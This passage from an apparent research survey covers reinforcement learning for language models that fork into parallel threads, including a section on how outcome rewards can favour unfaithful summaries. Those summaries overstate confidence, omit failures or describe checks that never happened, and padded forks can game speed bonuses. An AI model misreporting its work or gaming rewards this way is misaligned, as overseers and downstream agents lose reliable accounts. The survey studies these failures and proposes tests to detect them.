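On mathematics, the share of bad items fell by more than three quarters, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.5% with a budget of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the trained summariser had no advantage over the untrained one, possibly because the model had room to rebuild what the untrained one left out. An outcome reward would therefore have provided only a weak training signal on mathematics, and a much stronger one on Futoshiki, where accuracy rose by 12 points.

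There are also cases in which an outcome reward has little or no reason to favour an honest summary:

- **Failed attempts.** If one thread finds the answer, the parent rarely needs to know what the others tried. If none does, leaving out the failures may cause the parent to repeat them, which wastes tokens but lowers an outcome reward only if the parent then fails.
- **Overstated confidence.** Suppose a thread's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the parent copies the answer either way, "the answer is 12" and "probably 12, but the last step is unchecked" both earn 0.7 on average. The warning has value only if the parent acts on it. If it prompts a check that fixes half the errors, the average rises to 0.85.
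- **Answers settled before the fork.** If the parent keeps its answer regardless, every summary earns the same reward. When the answer is right, training reinforces the summary along with everything else in the rollout, even if the summary describes a check that never happened.

An outcome reward can favour an inaccurate summary. If a thread calculates 464 but its summary gives the correct value, 467, without explaining the change, the summary misreports the thread but helps the parent thread.

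Overconfidence grows as results pass through more agents. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that is weighing several explanations but has to return one answer. The next agent receives the answer without the doubts and treats it as a settled premise. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents trained only on outcomes often reasoned in ways their evidence didn't support, even when they answered correctly. This is some evidence that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make reasoning faithful. The paper added rewards for faithful reasoning. Its agents didn't fork, but the same approach could be used to check a thread's summary against the thread.

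### Errors in subagents' reports

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' outputs matched what those agents had read. They examined three open-source research systems, in which searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes a report with citations. For each sampled sentence, a language model looked for supporting passages in the agent's own inputs, then checked whether the citations were complete. Because each agent is judged against its own inputs, it isn't blamed for an earlier agent's mistake.

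| System | Mistakes in researchers' notes | Mistakes in summaries of one document |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI-Q | 70.8% | Not applicable |
| MS-Agent | 46.6% | 0.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | 50.0% | 14.9% |

These figures include missing citations. In the researchers' notes, unsupported or only partly supported claims made up 79% of AI-Q's mistakes and 92% of MS-Agent's, or about 56% and 43% of all sampled sentences. Combining several sources seems much harder than condensing one. AI-Q's searchers, which summarise all the results of a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

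The judge's exact verdict matched people's on only 76% of 50 sentences. The agents also ran on models of different strength, so their roles don't explain all the differences between them. Still, error rates this high make it unwise to assume that a subagent's report is accurate.

Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q's join with the original snippets from the pages they cited. The share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the quality score hardly changed, from 52.6 to 52.4. The standard error on each percentage was about four points, so the gain in supported claims is only suggestive. The share of citations that were relevant rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%. Returning selected passages is a sensible compromise between returning everything and returning only a paraphrase.

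Leaving details out of a summary can change what the next agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs in which one agent must pass on a restriction, such as a requirement for approval. Shortening the text can drop part of the restriction or turn an order to stop into a caution. Repeating other agents' agreement can hide an objection and make it look as if everyone agrees. A parent that combines several threads could make the same mistakes when it summarises a disagreement.

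Nested forks add another risk, because the parent may receive a summary of other summaries. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a series of agents pass on notes of 300 characters. The results cover the ten tasks for each model where these handoffs had hurt performance most. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the original, so changing agents didn't cause the loss. For two of the three models, most of the loss (70% and 82%) came from writing each new note from the previous note instead of the full record. For the weakest model, this repeated rewriting accounted for 40% of the loss, and a single compression accounted for as much. This suggests keeping the original threads available when a parent reports to its own parent.

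### Correct threads that the parent ignores

A parent can also receive a correct result and discard it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) had three models debate 1,754 questions. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) found that at least one line of reasoning had reached the correct answer in 80% of the cases where both a vote and its own method for merging reasoning gave wrong answers.

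Reading the reasoning helps a model recover correct answers that a majority vote would miss, but not reliably. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that compared four agents' reasoning recovered the correct answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where it had been outvoted.

A parent can report its threads faithfully and still choose the wrong answer. It can also misreport them and choose the right one. If two threads answer 8 and one answers 7, a parent that writes that all three agree on 8 is unfaithful, even when 8 is correct. None of these minority-answer figures separates wrong choices from misreporting.

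### Changing a summary and continuing the run

Reading a transcript can't establish dependence, because a parent may mention a summary without using it. The more direct test is to change the summary and see whether the answer changes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) uses four changes on summaries of an agent's past experience, and all four would suit thread summaries:

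- Remove the content but keep the introductory words, to test whether the format alone has an effect.
- Corrupt the logic, for example by reversing cause and effect.
- Insert a summary from an unrelated task.
- Replace the content with meaningless symbols.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, testing 14 models with no special training in forking. Each model had to summarise three documents and could call a subagent that returned five sentences about each document. The researchers replaced one main claim with a false one, such as the claim that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses convolution instead of attention.

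The false claim appeared in 40.1% of the final summaries, with rates ranging from 22.5% to 61.4% across models. The rate was 26.8% on items that the models got right without the subagent. A model can leave a false claim out of a short summary without detecting that it is false, so the other 59.9% aren't all cases of detection.

Another of their tests is more direct because the false claim determines the answer. Models answered questions about long documents using a subagent's report that contained a false claim, and they adopted the claim 94.7% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly by themselves, they adopted it 91.9% of the time. The answers clearly depended on the reports, but the models rarely caught the errors in them, which is the weakness of a message-only join in practice.

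A model's comments on a false result can also be misleading. When the researchers corrupted a program's output instead of a subagent's, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs where they went on to give the false result. A reader who saw the doubt in the reasoning might wrongly expect the answer to reflect it.

Yang, Song and colleagues also tried to fix this problem with GRPO, rewarding correct answers after both true and false search results. Adoption of false results fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in one model but rose slightly in two others. The experiment was small and tested search results rather than threads, but it gives reason to doubt that an outcome reward alone will teach a parent thread to check the summaries it receives.

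### A test for models trained to fork

No single published study appears to measure whether reports from threads are accurate, whether they are complete, and whether the final answer depends on them, in a model trained to fork. *From Delegation to Coordination* comes closest because its judge compares reports with evidence, but the judge's labels don't record omissions separately or show whether an answer depends on a report.

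APR would be an easy place to start testing faithfulness, because Pan and colleagues have released their model and a program can check everything in Countdown. The program would count distortions, where a child returns a solution that its search never found, and serious omissions, where a child finds a solution but fails to return it.

To test whether the parent's answer depends on the messages it receives, researchers would stop the run at the join, change a message and let the parent continue. Editing a finished transcript isn't enough because, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out, it can't show whether an agent would have recovered from the error. Researchers would also have to rerun the parent with unchanged messages, since its answers vary by chance. If the final answer changes in 10% of the unchanged runs and 45% of the altered ones, the alteration accounts for the difference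 of 35 percentage points.

Redundant threads, like those Qian and colleagues found when they repeated Parallel-R1, make the result harder to interpret. If two summaries give the same answer, deleting either one may change nothing even though the parent uses both. The test should therefore also alter all matching summaries together.

Replacing the message with the thread's full text would test for other omissions. If the parent then answers correctly more often, the message left out something the parent needed. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the parent was never trained to read full threads. Running all these tests before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of threads, would show whether training on final answers makes the messages more faithful.

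Countdown is a poor test for overstated confidence or selective evidence, because its messages leave little room for either. Testing for them would require running the same experiment on research agents like Kimi's, with a judge comparing each report with the pages its subagent read.

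## Which fork and merge policies the models learn

Reinforcement learning shapes a model's fork policy and merge policy. The fork policy determines when the model forks, how many threads it creates and what instructions it gives them. The merge policy determines what the threads return and how the parent uses it. The table compares ten systems.

| System | Starting model | Reward | Trigger rate | Number and timing of forks | What returns at the join | Parts trained |
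|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APR | 228 million parameters, from scratch | Correct answer | Not reported | 8.2 children per puzzle; demonstrations fork at random | Message | Parent and children |
| Multiverse-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None (imitation only) | 46–76%, by benchmark | Not reported | Full text and conclusion | Parent and threads |
| Parallel-R1, isolated threads | Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct answer, with or without a forking bonus in 20% of steps | 63% with the bonus, 14% without | Moves later in the solution during training | Full text and summary | Parent and threads |
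| AsyncThink | Qwen3-4B | Correct answer, format, busy workers | Not reported | Rises during training on Countdown; organizer keeps working | Message | Organizer and workers |
| NPR | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Correct answer; malformed attempts discarded | 100% | Blocks from start to finish | Full text and takeaway | Parent and threads |
| ThreadWeaver | Qwen3-8B | Correct answer, capped speed bonus | 85% on AIME 2024 | About 4 forks of 2.5 threads before reinforcement learning | Full text | Parent and threads |
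| Parason | 8 billion parameters | Correct answer, bonuses for threaded text, sometimes a penalty on the critical path | 54–99%, by reward | Not reported | Full text | Parent and threads |
| Kimi K2.5 | About a trillion parameters | Result, temporary bonuses for subagents | Not reported | Up to 100 subagents, in stages | Message, sometimes files | Orchestrator only |
| PaCoRe | 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 | Correct answer | Fixed | 5 to 37 attempts, in rounds | Conclusion of each attempt | Merge only |
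| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Correct final answers | Fixed | 8 attempts at the start | Full text, in sets of 4 | Attempts and merge, with separate advantages |

### Differences that don't come from the policy

ThreadWeaver scores 79.9% on AIME 2024 and Parallel-R1 at most 19.4%, but they had different starting models and demonstrations. When Lian and colleagues trained Parallel-R1's starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to imitate ThreadWeaver's 959 rewritten traces, it scored 32.4%, 13 points higher than Parallel-R1 after reinforcement learning. Better demonstrations can therefore explain a good part of the gap without any difference in reward. ThreadWeaver's stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, probably explains most of the rest, since it solved 76.0% before it learned to fork.

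The best training schedule can also depend on the starting model. Multiverse got better results by starting with sequential examples and gradually moving to parallel ones. When Lian and colleagues tried this schedule on Qwen3-8B, accuracy after imitation training was 73.4%, compared with 74.5% when they used only parallel examples. They suspect that if a model is already good at sequential reasoning, the sequential examples just reinforce its old habits.

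Tasks matter too. APR worked on a puzzle with many independent first moves, and Moonshot chose K2.5's training tasks because a single agent would struggle with them. Most of the other systems worked on competition mathematics, where later steps often need earlier results. Even for one model on one benchmark, the benefit of forking varies by problem. On AIME 2024, ThreadWeaver's average speedup over the sequential baseline was as high as 1.47x on individual problems, while some problems took slightly longer.

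The trigger rate is at least repeatable. For Multiverse-32B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, Wu and colleagues' measurements average 68.0%, and *Parason* reports 65.6%. But the rate counts an answer with one trivial fork the same as one with six substantial forks. Its meaning can also change when others report it. Xie and Lian describe NPR's 100% as the proportion of tokens written in parallel, but Wu and colleagues' formula counts solutions. The proportion of tokens can't be 100%, because NPR writes its plans and takeaways sequentially.

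### Scoring four correct answers

Suppose a model solves the same problem in four ways:

- **Sequential.** It writes 10,000 tokens without forking.
- **Useful fork.** It writes 14,000 tokens in total, but the critical path is only 8,000.
- **Nominal fork.** It adds a short parallel block that contributes almost nothing, for a total of 10,400 tokens and a critical path of 10,100.
- **Padded fork.** It runs 10,000 tokens of useless threads alongside the real work, for a total of 20,000 and a critical path of 10,000.

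The table shows how these answers score with Parallel-R1's forking bonus and ThreadWeaver's speed bonus. It also includes a wrong answer with the same token counts as the useful fork.

| Answer | Total tokens | Critical path | Parallel-R1 | ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Useful fork | 14,000 | 8,000 | 1.2 | 1.200 |
| Nominal fork | 10,400 | 10,100 | 1.2 | 1.014 |
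| Padded fork | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.200 |
| Wrong answer, forked | 14,000 | 8,000 | −1.0 | 0 |

Parallel-R1 gives the same bonus to all three correct answers that fork, although only one of them saves time. If the four correct answers form a group, GRPO gives each forked answer an advantage of +0.58 and the sequential answer −1.73. The alternating schedule limits this bias toward forking, because in eight of every ten steps all four answers earn 1.0 and each has an advantage of zero.

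ThreadWeaver handles the nominal fork much better. Its bonus is 0.5 × (1 − 10,100 / 10,400) ≈ 0.014, which is below the group's average bonus, so the nominal fork gets an advantage of −0.09, close to the sequential answer's −0.10. But the padded fork gets the full 0.2 bonus and the same +0.10 advantage as the useful fork, even though it saves no time and doubles the computation. A penalty on the critical path, which *Parason* uses in some runs, would give the useful fork a higher reward than the padded one, because its path is 2,000 tokens shorter.

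Neither system gives a bonus for a wrong answer. Suppose that all four attempts at a hard problem fail and only one of them forks. If the bonus didn't depend on correctness, the rewards might be 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Ordinary GRPO would then give the forked attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as it gives the only correct answer in a group of four, and the model would learn to fork on problems where forking hadn't helped. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would reduce the advantage to +0.15, but training would still favor forking on these problems. When the bonus requires a correct answer, all four attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

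Chi and colleagues left this safeguard out of AsyncThink, so a failed attempt scores higher when its workers are busy than when they are idle.

### A shared reward and an orchestrator's reward

ThreadWeaver and AsyncThink give all the text in a run the same advantage, so each update changes how the model writes as a parent and as a thread. K2.5's training updates only the orchestrator.

A shared reward trains the model both to assign subtasks and to solve them, and most of the text it reinforces is for solving them. In the 17,491 traces that ThreadWeaver learned from before reinforcement learning, an average of 68% of the tokens were in parallel blocks. The instructions that divide the work are far shorter, typically a sentence or two per thread. Accuracy can therefore rise considerably even if the model keeps dividing the work in the same way.

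When the subagents are frozen, rewarding the orchestrator can improve only its instructions, its own work and its use of the subagents' reports. If the orchestrator tells a subagent to "check the other case" without saying which one, it has to learn to write a clearer instruction, whereas a subagent trained on a shared reward could learn to guess what such instructions usually mean. But the orchestrator then learns what works for those particular subagents, which may be one reason K2.5 did poorly with unfamiliar ones in SwarmBench.

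The two kinds of reward also train different parts of the merge. In APR and AsyncThink, a thread can learn to write more useful messages and the parent can learn to use them. In ThreadWeaver and Parason, a program pastes in each thread's full text, so the thread can't choose what to return. K2.5's subagents choose what to report, but they can't learn from the result. PaCoRe trains only the final model's use of messages that an earlier model wrote.

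Some decisions have received little training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create subagents, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Among 84 curated sources up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. Liu and colleagues' message-passing model can stop threads that are no longer needed, but it learned this by imitation. Zhang also found only two sources with training signals for single messages, compared with 23 for whole agents and eight for orchestrators.

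### Whether forking lasts without a reward for it

Forking lasted in some systems and faded in others, most likely because some training set-ups made forking useful to the model even without a bonus.

In APR, AsyncThink and K2.5, forking gave the model more room to work than a single thread or agent had. APR and AsyncThink kept forking without a bonus, and K2.5 kept forking with only temporary bonuses.

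Parallel-R1 had no such incentive, and it mostly stopped forking under the accuracy reward. An outcome reward discourages forking if forks lower accuracy even slightly. If forked answers were right 58% of the time and unforked ones 60%, the unforked answers would earn 0.02 more on average, and over hundreds of updates that difference could make the model fork much less often.

One possible explanation from Xie and Lian is that forking conflicts with the sequential text used in pretraining. APR provides no evidence on this because its model never trained on ordinary text. AsyncThink and K2.5 are better evidence because both started from pretrained models. Both kept forking, so a suitable task or budget can overcome any such conflict. To test the role of the budget, researchers could repeat Parallel-R1's training with several limits on the length of a single thread and keep everything else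 the same. If forking lasted only under the tighter limits, the budget would be the cause.

The other systems provide less evidence. Forking can't decline in NPR because its training discards other formats. Neither ThreadWeaver nor Parason reports an otherwise identical run without its bonuses. In Parason, the smallest subtask bonus didn't prevent a decline in forking when training also penalized the critical path, which suggests that a bonus can be too small.

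### Better division or more computation

More computation or better problem-solving in general can explain most of the measured gains. On Countdown, a model forced to use ten child threads had almost the same accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Parason's largest trial bonus raised accuracy by two points and total tokens by about half.

ThreadWeaver uses only about 5% more tokens than its sequential baseline. Lian and colleagues helped separate the sources of its gains by repeating reinforcement learning without parallel threads in the model's training attempts, then testing the model on AIME 2024.

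| Training after imitation of the model's own traces | Accuracy | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, sequential attempts | 78.4% | 17,300 |
| Reinforcement learning, parallel attempts | 79.9% | 16,900 |

Most of the improvement evidently didn't require the model to practise real forks, since sequential attempts provided 4.4 of the 5.9 points gained. Running threads in parallel during training added the other 1.5 points, or about 14 of 960 test attempts, and shortened the critical path by 2%. These differences are small enough that a second training run could change them.

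Two other results are more encouraging. AsyncThink's organizer learned to schedule work better on Countdown, although this doesn't show it chose better subtasks. Rewarding subagents separately helped in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, but some of the gain may have come from the subagents getting better at the work itself rather than from delegation.

A better test would be to save the outlines that ThreadWeaver's model writes before and after reinforcement learning, then have both versions carry out both sets with the same number of threads and the same length limits.

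| | Outlines from before training | Outlines from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Threads by the earlier model | Starting point | Gain from better division |
| Threads by the later model | Gain from better solving | Both gains |

ThreadWeaver suits this experiment because its outlines are ordinary text and a separate program starts the threads. The experiment would also have to keep the text before the fork unchanged, since that text may already contain part of the solution.

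### Dividing work, trying alternatives and checking

Models use forks for all three purposes, but published evidence doesn't establish how often. In Parallel-R1, the main evidence that the model shifted to using forks for checking is that they moved later in the solution. Parason's figures for trials come from existing models' ordinary reasoning, not from forks that a trained model chose to make.

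Some forking habits come directly from the demonstrations. Lian and colleagues told GPT-5 that different ways of rechecking an answer are often independent, and that the two sides of an "if" and "else" should run as separate threads. They also told it not to interpret a problem in parallel with solving it, and to avoid very uneven blocks. A model trained on GPT-5's output would copy this mix of uses before receiving any reward. In Parallel-R1, the parent doesn't give its threads separate tasks, so they are more likely to repeat the same work.

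The prompt may also have an effect. When Zheng's team removed the detailed instructions for parallel thinking, the average accuracy of Parallel-R1's ordinary-attention variant fell from 48.9% to 47.1%, although its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose slightly. The paper doesn't report whether the model forked less often or used its forks differently.

Deleting a thread's result at the join and letting the parent continue would reveal more about a fork's purpose than its label or position does:

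- If the threads divide the work, deleting any one of them removes something the parent needs, so it has to redo that part or fail.
- If they are alternatives, deleting a failed attempt changes little, while deleting the only success usually matters.
- If a thread checks an existing answer, deleting it should matter mainly when the answer is wrong.
- If the threads duplicate each other, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting all of them may.

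The parent would need a token limit after the join, or it could repeat the missing work. Measuring this at several points in training would show whether Parallel-R1's forks really change from exploration to verification.

### Learned forks and a simple rule

If a fixed rule places forks as well as a trained model does, training a fork policy may not be worth the effort. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that needs no training. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution, always choosing the most probable token. A program finds the position where the model's confidence is lowest, discards everything after it, and samples 32 continuations from there. It then returns the most common final answer.

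On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than a vote over 32 solutions sampled from the beginning. It also cut running time on AIME 2025 by 38% to 57%. Accuracy was usually similar, but for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, it fell from 66.9% to 62.1%.

The largest saving was with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where the total fell from 20.2 million tokens to 14.2 million. Sharing the opening explains less than 2 million of that, since it means writing up to 2,048 tokens once instead of 32 times for each of 30 problems. The remaining 4 million or more must come from shorter continuations, perhaps because the opening commits the model to a direct approach.

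Fork-Think's measure of confidence is also doubtful. The paper's formula averages the log probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, and the program forks where this average is lowest. If one token has a probability of 0.991 and the next nine have 0.001 each, the average is about −6.2. If all ten have a probability of 0.1, it is about −2.3. The formula as printed therefore favors forking where the model is almost certain, which is the opposite of what the paper describes.

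Al-Khalili and colleagues also tested the highest average and the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The table gives accuracy after voting.

| | Fork at the start | Lowest average (Fork-Think) | Highest average | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 80.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek 8B | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024, Phi-4 14B | 77.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
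| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 83.3% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, Phi-4 14B | 62.6% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

The highest-average and highest-entropy columns match in three of the six rows, and the two variants used similar numbers of tokens. This fits the suspicion that the highest average marks uncertainty. Either way, forking at uncertain positions did not consistently improve accuracy. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of the differences are about one problem or less.

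The researchers also found that accuracy was higher for forks at some later positions than for forks at the start. But each problem has its own forking position, so the problems with later forks may have been easier. Forking the same problems at several fixed positions would control for difficulty.

Fork-Think does not compare its method with a model trained to fork, and results from other papers are a poor substitute. On AIME 2024, Fork-Think reached 81.8% with Qwen3-8B, and ThreadWeaver reached 79.9% with a further trained version of the same model. But Fork-Think used about 473,000 tokens per problem, while ThreadWeaver used 21,100. The two methods also have different purposes. Each Fork-Think continuation is a complete solution, so the method reduces the compute needed for voting but doesn't divide a single answer into shorter parts.

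The most direct comparison is on Countdown, where a fixed rule of ten children matched the trained policy's accuracy. No comparable test exists for mathematics or web research. A fair test would compare a trained policy with several fixed rules, using the same starting model, number of threads and total tokens. The rules could include forking at random, forking at the start, and forking where entropy is high, with the model writing the threads' instructions each time. A learned policy would be worth training if it gave higher accuracy or a shorter critical path under those conditions.

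A rule also lets an operator match the number of threads to the available hardware. Lian and colleagues note that ThreadWeaver's model has no information about how many GPUs it can use, so it may start too many threads on a small server and too few on a large one. They suggest describing the hardware in the model's input and varying it during training. Pan and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by training versions of APR that take the number of child threads as an input.
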